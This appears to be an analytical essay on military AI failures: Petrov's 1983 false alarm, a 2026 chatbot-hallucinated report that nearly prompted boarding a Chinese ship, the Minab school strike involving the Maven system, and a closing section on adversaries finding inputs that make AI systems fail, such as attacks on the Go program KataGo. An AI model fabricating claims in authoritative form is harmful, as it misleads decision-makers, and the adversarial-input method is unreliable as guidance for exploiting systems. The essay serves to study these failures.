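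The satellites' sensors were designed to detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so a missile would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. That night the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors, and the software classified the bright spots as launches. The software had applied its rule to an input its designers had not expected, and no part of the system had broken.

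Petrov later gave several reasons for his disbelief. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attacker who sent five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although they could have detected the missiles only later in their flight. He admitted he was far from certain and had relied partly on intuition. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, then had to wait to learn whether he was right.

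Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear decisions presumably imagine someone like Petrov.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Petrov had good grounds for doubt even without knowing what had gone wrong. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the detector catches 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack on average, and the detector would almost certainly report it. It would also give about 100 false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that any one alarm is real:

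P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is therefore real about 1% of the time. The 99% is the chance of an alarm during an attack, though it is easy to misread as the chance that an alarm is real.

Improving the detector's catch rate to 100% would change the answer very little. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise it to about 9%. The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was in the first place:

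| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Nobody knew which row applied in September 1983. An officer who believed the crisis had made an attack a thousand times more likely would have had reason to trust the same alarm. This is why Petrov's point about the number of missiles was so valuable. Suppose only one attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, which reduces a 91% chance to about 17%.

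Independent confirmation makes an alarm more credible. If a ground radar had the same error rates as the satellites, and its errors were independent of theirs, an alarm from both would raise the chance of a real attack from 1% to 91%. Five launches reported by one satellite system are much weaker evidence, because the same sunlit clouds can cause all five reports.

A 1% chance of nuclear attack is still far too large to ignore. The right response also depends on the risk of waiting, which is lower for a country whose forces could retaliate after being hit. For such a country, a doubtful alarm is a reason to look for other evidence before doing anything irreversible.

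### The chatbot and the ship's manifest

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), made the second incident public on 18 September 2026. It had happened that spring, during the American war with Iran. According to Hindustan Times, the war began over Washington's vow to keep Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons, so a ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme was the kind of threat officers expected. The crew of the Vincennes had also fitted ambiguous evidence to an attack they expected.

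An analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

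Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

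CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and not all of them supported every detail. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

### What is still unconfirmed

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. Ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants use some of the same goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel. If the manifest listed such goods, the chatbot may have exaggerated a weak but real clue; otherwise, its claim was a hallucination. One source called the report "entirely false", which fits a hallucination better but does not rule out an exaggeration.

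It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the two may make similar errors, but the difference would matter for secrecy. Most accounts indicate that the chatbot drew on classified government data, which would suggest a government system. But according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the classified material into the chatbot. If that is right and the chatbot was commercial, the analyst also gave secrets to a private company.

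It is least certain how close the two countries came to a clash. The accounts do not establish how far the boarding team was from the ship, whether a commander had given the final order, or whether any Chinese warship was close enough to respond. One source judged that the report "almost started a war". Israel National News attributes that statement to the same person who called the report entirely false, but The Indian Express attributes it to someone else.

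The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* credits the story to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, but the other accounts trace it to CNN's unnamed sources. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article by the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, describes their example as "independently unverified". The basic story is plausible, since language models are known to invent claims and four sources agreed on the planned interception, but its more dramatic details need better evidence.

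### Why the second use of AI mattered

The first use of AI produced the error, and the second made that error hard to notice. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and can discount it, but a standard intelligence report looks like the work of a trained analyst. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, describes it as the kind of document military officials trust.

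Readers usually have good reason to trust the format of an intelligence report. American intelligence rules require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how certain they are, so readers take the format as a sign that somebody has done this work. A language model can reproduce the format, including its confident and impersonal tone, when nobody has.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. This is a reasonable guess about the analyst, although TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has established whether the analyst knew about the mistake. It describes the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved, so they trusted a colleague and a familiar document. Training officers to be sceptical of machines does not help if they do not know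 they are reading a machine's work.

The analyst could have hidden the claim's origin without AI, by typing it into a template and leaving out the source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at the Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the evidence. Writing a report by hand also takes time, and an author who has to fill in the sources may notice that there are none.

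Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a chatbot was probably the wrong tool, because nobody had designed it for choosing targets. He wants the military to teach its staff when to use each kind of AI. But the Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026 had promised to give all three million staff leading AI models "at all classification levels", so an analyst who used a chatbot was doing roughly what the leadership encouraged. Tyler Saltsman, head of EdgeRunner AI, told the same news organisation that the military should use smaller models that run offline and are trained for specific missions, which his company sells. Such models might protect secrets better, but they can also hallucinate, and an analyst could still paste their answers into a report.

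Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for checking the results. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials said AI has also put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.

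Here too, most warnings can be false because the event is rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot flags 99% of those ships but also 1% of harmless ones. Only about 1% of its warnings would be real. The analyst may already have had reason to suspect this ship. If that raised the starting chance to 1 in 100, half of the warnings would be real. These error rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Neither result would justify an armed boarding before somebody had read the manifest.

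The number of false warnings also grows with the number of questions. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million had led to a serious false warning, there would have been tens of them. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

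### Evidence on request

A system can also mislead an analyst without inventing anything. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist, was the first AI adviser to US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. The Iranian news article *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, from Young Journalists Club, recounts a scenario he described in an interview in late 2026. An officer suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may have a military connection. The officer asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea rather than test it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong target.

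The system has done what the officer asked and collected whatever agreed with the hypothesis. Such a search can find many matches by coincidence. If a military database holds 15 million records of vehicles, phone calls and movements, and one record in 1,000 happens to fit the officer's suspicion, the search will return 15,000 items about an innocent house. Those items should raise the officer's suspicion only if the same search would return fewer for a house chosen at random.

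Young Journalists Club points out that many of the items may also repeat a single original source or build on the same chain of inferences. Fifteen thousand copies of one mistaken report provide no more evidence than the original, just as five launches reported by one satellite system were not five independent confirmations.

Officers could reduce the problem by also asking for evidence against their hypothesis and checking how many separate sources the results come from. Moore reportedly wants officers to be able to inspect the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before they make a final decision. He also thinks the speed of AI should give people more time for judgement. A search that takes seconds instead of days could in principle do that, but the pressure that CNN's sources described suggests that organisations may use the time to produce more reports instead.

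### What a boarding could have caused

Warships generally need the consent of a merchant ship's home country to board it on the high seas, with exceptions for cases such as piracy. China would probably have treated an armed boarding without consent as a serious violation, particularly once the Americans had found nothing. The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

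The closest precedent ended without violence. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found none of the chemicals. Beijing demanded an apology and Washington refused. American intelligence could evidently be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before chatbots existed, but in 1993 the governments had several weeks to argue about it before anyone searched the ship.

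A sudden armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous. The ship's crew might have resisted, or a nearby Chinese warship might have tried to help, and a death on either side would have made it harder for both governments to back down. Even then, war between them would have been far from certain, since both had strong reasons to avoid it. Damage to American credibility was more likely. The next time Washington accused a ship of carrying nuclear parts, other governments would have had a recent reason to doubt the accusation, even if it was true.

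In 2024 the American and Chinese governments jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating uses the ship to show the limits of such a rule. People made every decision in this case, but an agreement about who gives the final order does not cover the information that person relies on.

Chinese commentators used the incident to argue for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi, an internet governance specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, two days after CNN's story. Beijing probably found its line of argument acceptable, but the article was not an official response.

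The concerns recorded in Congress were about AI in targeting more generally. According to Young Journalists Club, a witness told a House human rights hearing on 16 September, two days before CNN's story, that having a button for human approval does not prove people have effective control. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who wanted the armed services and intelligence committees to examine what AI-enabled weapons can do and how people supervise them. She did not mention the ship, and said she had no reason to believe AI had played any part in targeting during the Iran war but needed to know for certain.

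### Time and reasons to doubt

Petrov had far less time than the Americans. A missile from the United States would reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and his superiors would have needed most of that to decide on a response. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours, and aircraft can follow it the whole way. The analyst and the commanders would probably have lost little by waiting for a check, unless the ship was about to enter a port where they could not reach it.

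| | Petrov, 1983 | The analyst, 2026 | The commanders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Minutes | No known deadline, but general pressure for speed | Probably hours or more |
| Knew where the claim came from | Yes, a new satellite system | Yes, a chatbot | Apparently not |
| Reason to doubt it | Too few missiles, no radar confirmation | Chatbots are known to invent claims | None visible in the report |
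| Independent evidence | Ground radar, after a delay | The manifest and original intelligence | The same, if they asked for it |

The person with the least time was the most sceptical, largely because he knew what had produced the warning and how it could fail. More time would not have helped the commanders unless something prompted them to use it. The analyst had both the chatbot's answer and the underlying intelligence, and so was in the best position to find the mistake.

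Petrov was on duty partly by luck. He had trained as an engineer and knew the warning system well, and he later said that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to use their own judgement. The Soviet Union later improved the system by comparing its data with those from a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle.

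The accounts of the 2026 incident do not explain why the officials took a closer look. If the military routinely checks the original intelligence before it boards a foreign ship, that procedure caught the error and would probably catch a similar one. But if one officer happened to become curious, the outcome depended on individual good sense, as Sagan found in many nuclear near misses.

If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, the commanders would have had a reason to doubt the identification from the start. But such a label would lose much of its value once most reports carried it, which may happen if AI becomes routine in intelligence work. Linking every important claim to the original record would be more useful, because an officer planning a boarding could then read the manifest.

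## The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American database listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for years. Nobody took a closer look at the intelligence in time, as somebody had in the case of the Chinese ship, which led officials to call off the boarding.

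The US military had prepared its target list with the Maven Smart System, which combines ordinary data software with machine learning and language models. The main accounts agree that AI did not invent the target but differ on whether it made people less likely to notice that the record was wrong. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report, so the public evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials and satellite images.

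### From a database entry to a missile

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system from the American company Palantir Technologies. It merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture that commanders use to choose targets and direct operations, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, reports that planners build a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend weapons.

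Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, ran inside Maven, but sources disagree about what it did there. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if "suggested" means Claude helped sort a list analysts had already compiled. Maven as a whole had a large role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

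The Minab base was a deliberate target, the military's term for a site selected in advance. Such targets start as entries in the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. An automated replacement is years late, although Congress's Government Accountability Office had pointed out the system's deficiencies by 2020. US Central Command (Centcom) maintains a list of targets built up over decades, which military lawyers examine.

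Before a campaign, planners load candidate targets into Maven and select those that fit the operation's aims. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the selection, then a launch crew fires the weapon. The military calls this sequence the kill chain. Bloomberg places Maven between the original intelligence and the later reviews.

Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software that compares satellite pictures in fine detail. Another optional step, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anybody vetted the Minab target or ran the software.

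### The strike and its victims

The two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week. According to Air Force Times, the two-storey building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Bloomberg's sources say the school site itself was among the recommended targets for the first day, so the missiles were apparently not strays aimed at the base.

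Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Its researchers identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to connect siblings and parents. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Three days after the strike, Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) put the number at 165. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, later gave 168, and Human Rights Watch (2026) gave at least 175 in March. Airwars' figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the higher ones. It is also the best documented, because others can check the list of names.

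### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the base. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis suggests that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website, and *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, notes that the school also appeared on Google Maps.

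The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) labelled the school a legitimate military target, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the targeting database, and that officials reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

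According to a New York Times article cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reporting, because the images would date from about 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised them. If the officials missed the changes, a newer image might not have helped unless somebody compared it with an old one.

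*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA analyst who alleged in a Sky documentary that the agency was far behind on revalidating its targets. He said that internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts repeatedly warned senior staff, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If the Minab building was a fully developed target, the rules called for at least one review after 2017. The reported reviews of the building suggest that more frequent checks would have helped only if someone had compared the record with what was on the ground.

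The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, officials dismissed correct warnings from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

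Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources say that staffing across several of them fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had not involved them. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. Bloomberg notes that nobody knows whether one would have raised doubts about the site, but the teams' work includes mapping the civilian buildings around a target, and this school was easy to find on a public map.

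### Did AI contribute?

Critics suspected AI within days, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing in public about military uses of Claude. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search might have revealed the school. Futurism reports that officials told The New York Times that bombing the school was "human error", regardless of how the military had selected it.

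These sources mostly described how the military usually handles a fixed target, and Albergotti wrote before details of the inquiry emerged. The claim that AI could have found the school may well be true, but apparently nobody ran such a search, so the claim is little evidence of how people behaved when they used Maven.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, also directs the blame away from the technology. She thinks unsuitable data probably led to the strike. She accepts that AI can spread such errors faster and make people overconfident, but says the Pentagon is responsible for deciding where to use AI and how carefully to check it. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed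 ten civilians. The closest precedent is probably the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people and shows that the military can make this type of mistake without a language model. American databases still had the embassy at its old address.

Bloomberg's September account draws on people who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and so had better access to the evidence. They described an accumulation of small failures, including old intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it remains unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

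Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users' understanding of a tool often differs from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. One person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. Maven may have worked as the contract required, but some users seem to have relied on a check that it did not yet perform, which makes Palantir's defence weaker in practice than in law.

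Some later articles went further than Bloomberg. NDTV wrote that over-reliance on AI "was behind" the tragedy, whereas Bloomberg's sources named it as one of several causes. The 24ur article notes that Bloomberg does not claim AI selected the school by itself. Many of these articles draw on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm it.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned an outdated record into a strike quickly and reduced the chances that anyone would question it. They consider it too narrow to ask only whether AI mistook a school for a base. Software produces more targets in less time, and a polished interface hides where the data came from and how old they are. People remain in the kill chain, but they increasingly approve what the software gives them. Woodcock and Dorsey value friction, by which they mean the delays that give people time to doubt and verify.

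They wrote this in July, two months before Bloomberg's sources described staff who had behaved much as the theory predicts. But they draw mainly on general findings about decision-support systems and have little direct evidence of what the Minab reviewers saw or did. A slow, manual process might also have approved the record, as several earlier reviews had done.

| Account | Part played by AI | Main fault | Weakness of the account |
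|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Little, for a fixed target already on file | Analysts and target lists | Describes usual practice more than this case |
| Crootof, April | Can spread bad data faster | The Pentagon's decision process | Came before much of the detailed reporting |
| Woodcock and Dorsey, July | Sped an old record into a strike | Old data combined with fast software | Little direct evidence about the reviewers |
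| Bloomberg, September | Staff expected it to catch errors | Several small failures | Unnamed sources and an unpublished inquiry |

A simple formula makes the accounts easier to compare. If the military has *N* targets, a share *s* of the records is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is *N* × *s* × (1 − *c*). If 1% of 1,000 records are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will miss one, and reviewers who catch half will miss five. If software also doubles the number of targets, reviewers who catch half will miss ten.

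Albergotti's sources blame *s*, the state of the records. Over-reliance on Maven would reduce *c*, and Woodcock and Dorsey add that AI raises *N*. Because the three factors multiply, all these accounts can be partly right. Even Albergotti, who rejects the claim that AI caused this strike, warns that automation could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be Maven's logs and the record of who approved the target. These could show whether the software recommended the school as a target for the first day or planners chose it. They could also show whether Claude summarised the file on the site and, if so, whether the summary included the age of the intelligence.

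AI's role in the strike depends mostly on whether the reviewers saw a warning. CNN's sources say that the target-development platform displayed warnings, while Bloomberg's say that staff wrongly expected Maven to supply them. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if different people saw them. If the reviewers saw a warning and dismissed it, the main causes were haste and command pressure, and better software might have made no difference. If they saw none and took that to mean the record was sound, over-reliance on AI played a real part.

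Investigators could also compare error rates. If earlier campaigns without Maven hit wrongly recorded sites just as often per target, AI mattered mainly by increasing the number of targets. If reviewers on the first day removed other outdated records, hurried reviews could still catch such errors, and the Minab strike needs a more specific explanation. On present evidence, the strike could hardly have happened without the false record, and Maven probably made some reviewers less careful, but nobody outside the inquiry can say how much difference that made.

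If Maven recommended the school as a target, the strike was an AI failure, even though the underlying error came from a database. It was also an accident if nobody meant to hit a school. Woodcock and Dorsey object that using records known to be outdated is arguably reckless, and so not legally an accident. But a strike can be both unintended and reckless, so calling this one an accident does not clear anyone of blame.

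### How long a reviewer would have had

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over that period without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers dividing the work would have about 29 minutes for each. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and of a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 in an hour.

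| Workload | One reviewer | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 48 hours | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 96 hours | 69 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

These figures don't estimate how long anyone spent on the school, because analysts had prepared many of the files long before the war and nobody has published the number of reviewers. The figures assume that reviewers work around the clock and that one person checks each target. If 20 people work eight hours each, the time per target drops from 29 minutes to under ten. If every target also needs two separate checks, each check gets less than five minutes.

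In a few minutes, a reviewer may be able to read a summary and look at one picture, but probably can't compare several years of images or search for notes in an unconnected system. A search on Google Maps takes less than a minute, but a reviewer at a classified computer may not have access to it. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets with such public maps automatically and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

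The military could also have used more people. Spending an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. That is far fewer than the thousands who, by Albergotti's account, gather intelligence and analyse images for such lists, though few of those thousands may have the right training. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme behind the system, described targeting as a dying career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

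The United States chose when to start the war, so its planners did not face the time pressure of a Patriot battery crew reacting to an incoming missile. Bloomberg's sources say the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners had a military reason to hit many sites at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But this did not justify including a site whose record nobody had properly checked, since leaving one building off a list of 1,000 would have made little difference to the surprise.

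### The denials

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. The United States and Israel publicly denied involvement, and President Donald Trump at first tried to blame Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible.

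Trump did not accept this finding. When a reporter asked him about it, he answered "I don't know about that", according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. On 14 July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike. Airwars notes that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

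The denials left open a worse explanation than an outdated database. Al Jazeera's investigation in the first week concluded that whoever hit the school had probably done so deliberately. An early admission, with evidence of the faulty record, would have given other governments a reason to believe the strike was a mistake, though it would not have satisfied everyone.

### Reactions abroad and in Congress

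In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission cannot punish anyone, but other governments can cite its finding when Washington accuses them of attacking civilians.

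Damage to military alliances is less evident. Some foreign allies attended a Centcom symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The effect on escalation is hard to isolate, because the strike was part of the opening attack in a war that the United States had already decided to fight.

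In Congress, 46 Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March, and more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, another group of Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October.

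The strike also figured in an attempt to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) describes an eight-count resolution that mentioned the cuts to civilian-harm staff made before the strike. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, which effectively killed it. Thomas Massie, who wrote the resolution, was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The resolution also covered military actions in Yemen and Venezuela and the legality of the whole war, so the close vote does not show how much the school strike mattered.

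Republicans had just lost heavily in the November elections. Some of them blamed the war and the resulting rise in petrol prices, but the evidence does not connect the losses to Minab in particular.

### The unpublished report

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been almost complete for several months. In October Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Mark Esper, Defense Secretary in Trump's first term, argued for openness and said the government should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

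CNN had reported in July that the military never ordered one of its standard reviews. According to Egypt Independent, analysts conducting such a review study all the relevant images and intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The review almost always begins immediately after a noteworthy strike, but none had begun for Minab by early July. Investigators did interview service members involved in the strike as part of the separate investigation announced in March.

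The elections passed without a published report. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news summarised an article in The Atlantic that still described the cause of the strike as undisclosed. The article also reported that the Pentagon had refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit Al Udeid, the base in Qatar that houses a Centcom headquarters. Murphy asked how Congress could decide on funding for a war it was not allowed to see.

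The Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March has gone further. In mid-November, officers briefed at least three of the bereaved families on the findings. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The Army has not formally published that report either, and families complained about a lack of accountability.

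Secrecy has not slowed the military's use of AI. The Pentagon has kept Maven and, according to The Decoder, has announced a new programme for AI agents. More automated checking may prevent similar mistakes, and the anomalies that Maven's new function reportedly caught are some evidence that it can. But unless outsiders know what went wrong in the original review, they cannot judge whether the function would have rejected the school as a target.

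Congress may still force the Pentagon to release its findings. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, though it could delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished. The Senate's draft has a similar requirement. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and can then subpoena the report.

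## Failures an enemy can cause

An opponent who can study an AI system may find an input that makes it fail, then save that input for when it will do the most damage. By contrast, no enemy planted the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

Ordinary tests are bad at finding the inputs an enemy could exploit because they measure average performance. Suppose an image classifier gets one picture in a million wrong. A test with 10,000 random pictures has only about a 1% chance of including an error. But an opponent who finds one such picture can show it to the classifier repeatedly and make it fail every time. Engineers call a system's results on the most damaging inputs its worst-case performance, which can be terrible even when average performance is excellent.

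The clearest experiments on this gap come from the board game Go, where the best programs play far better than people and researchers can count wins and losses over thousands of games.

### How a strong program loses to a weak one

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations. Programmers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

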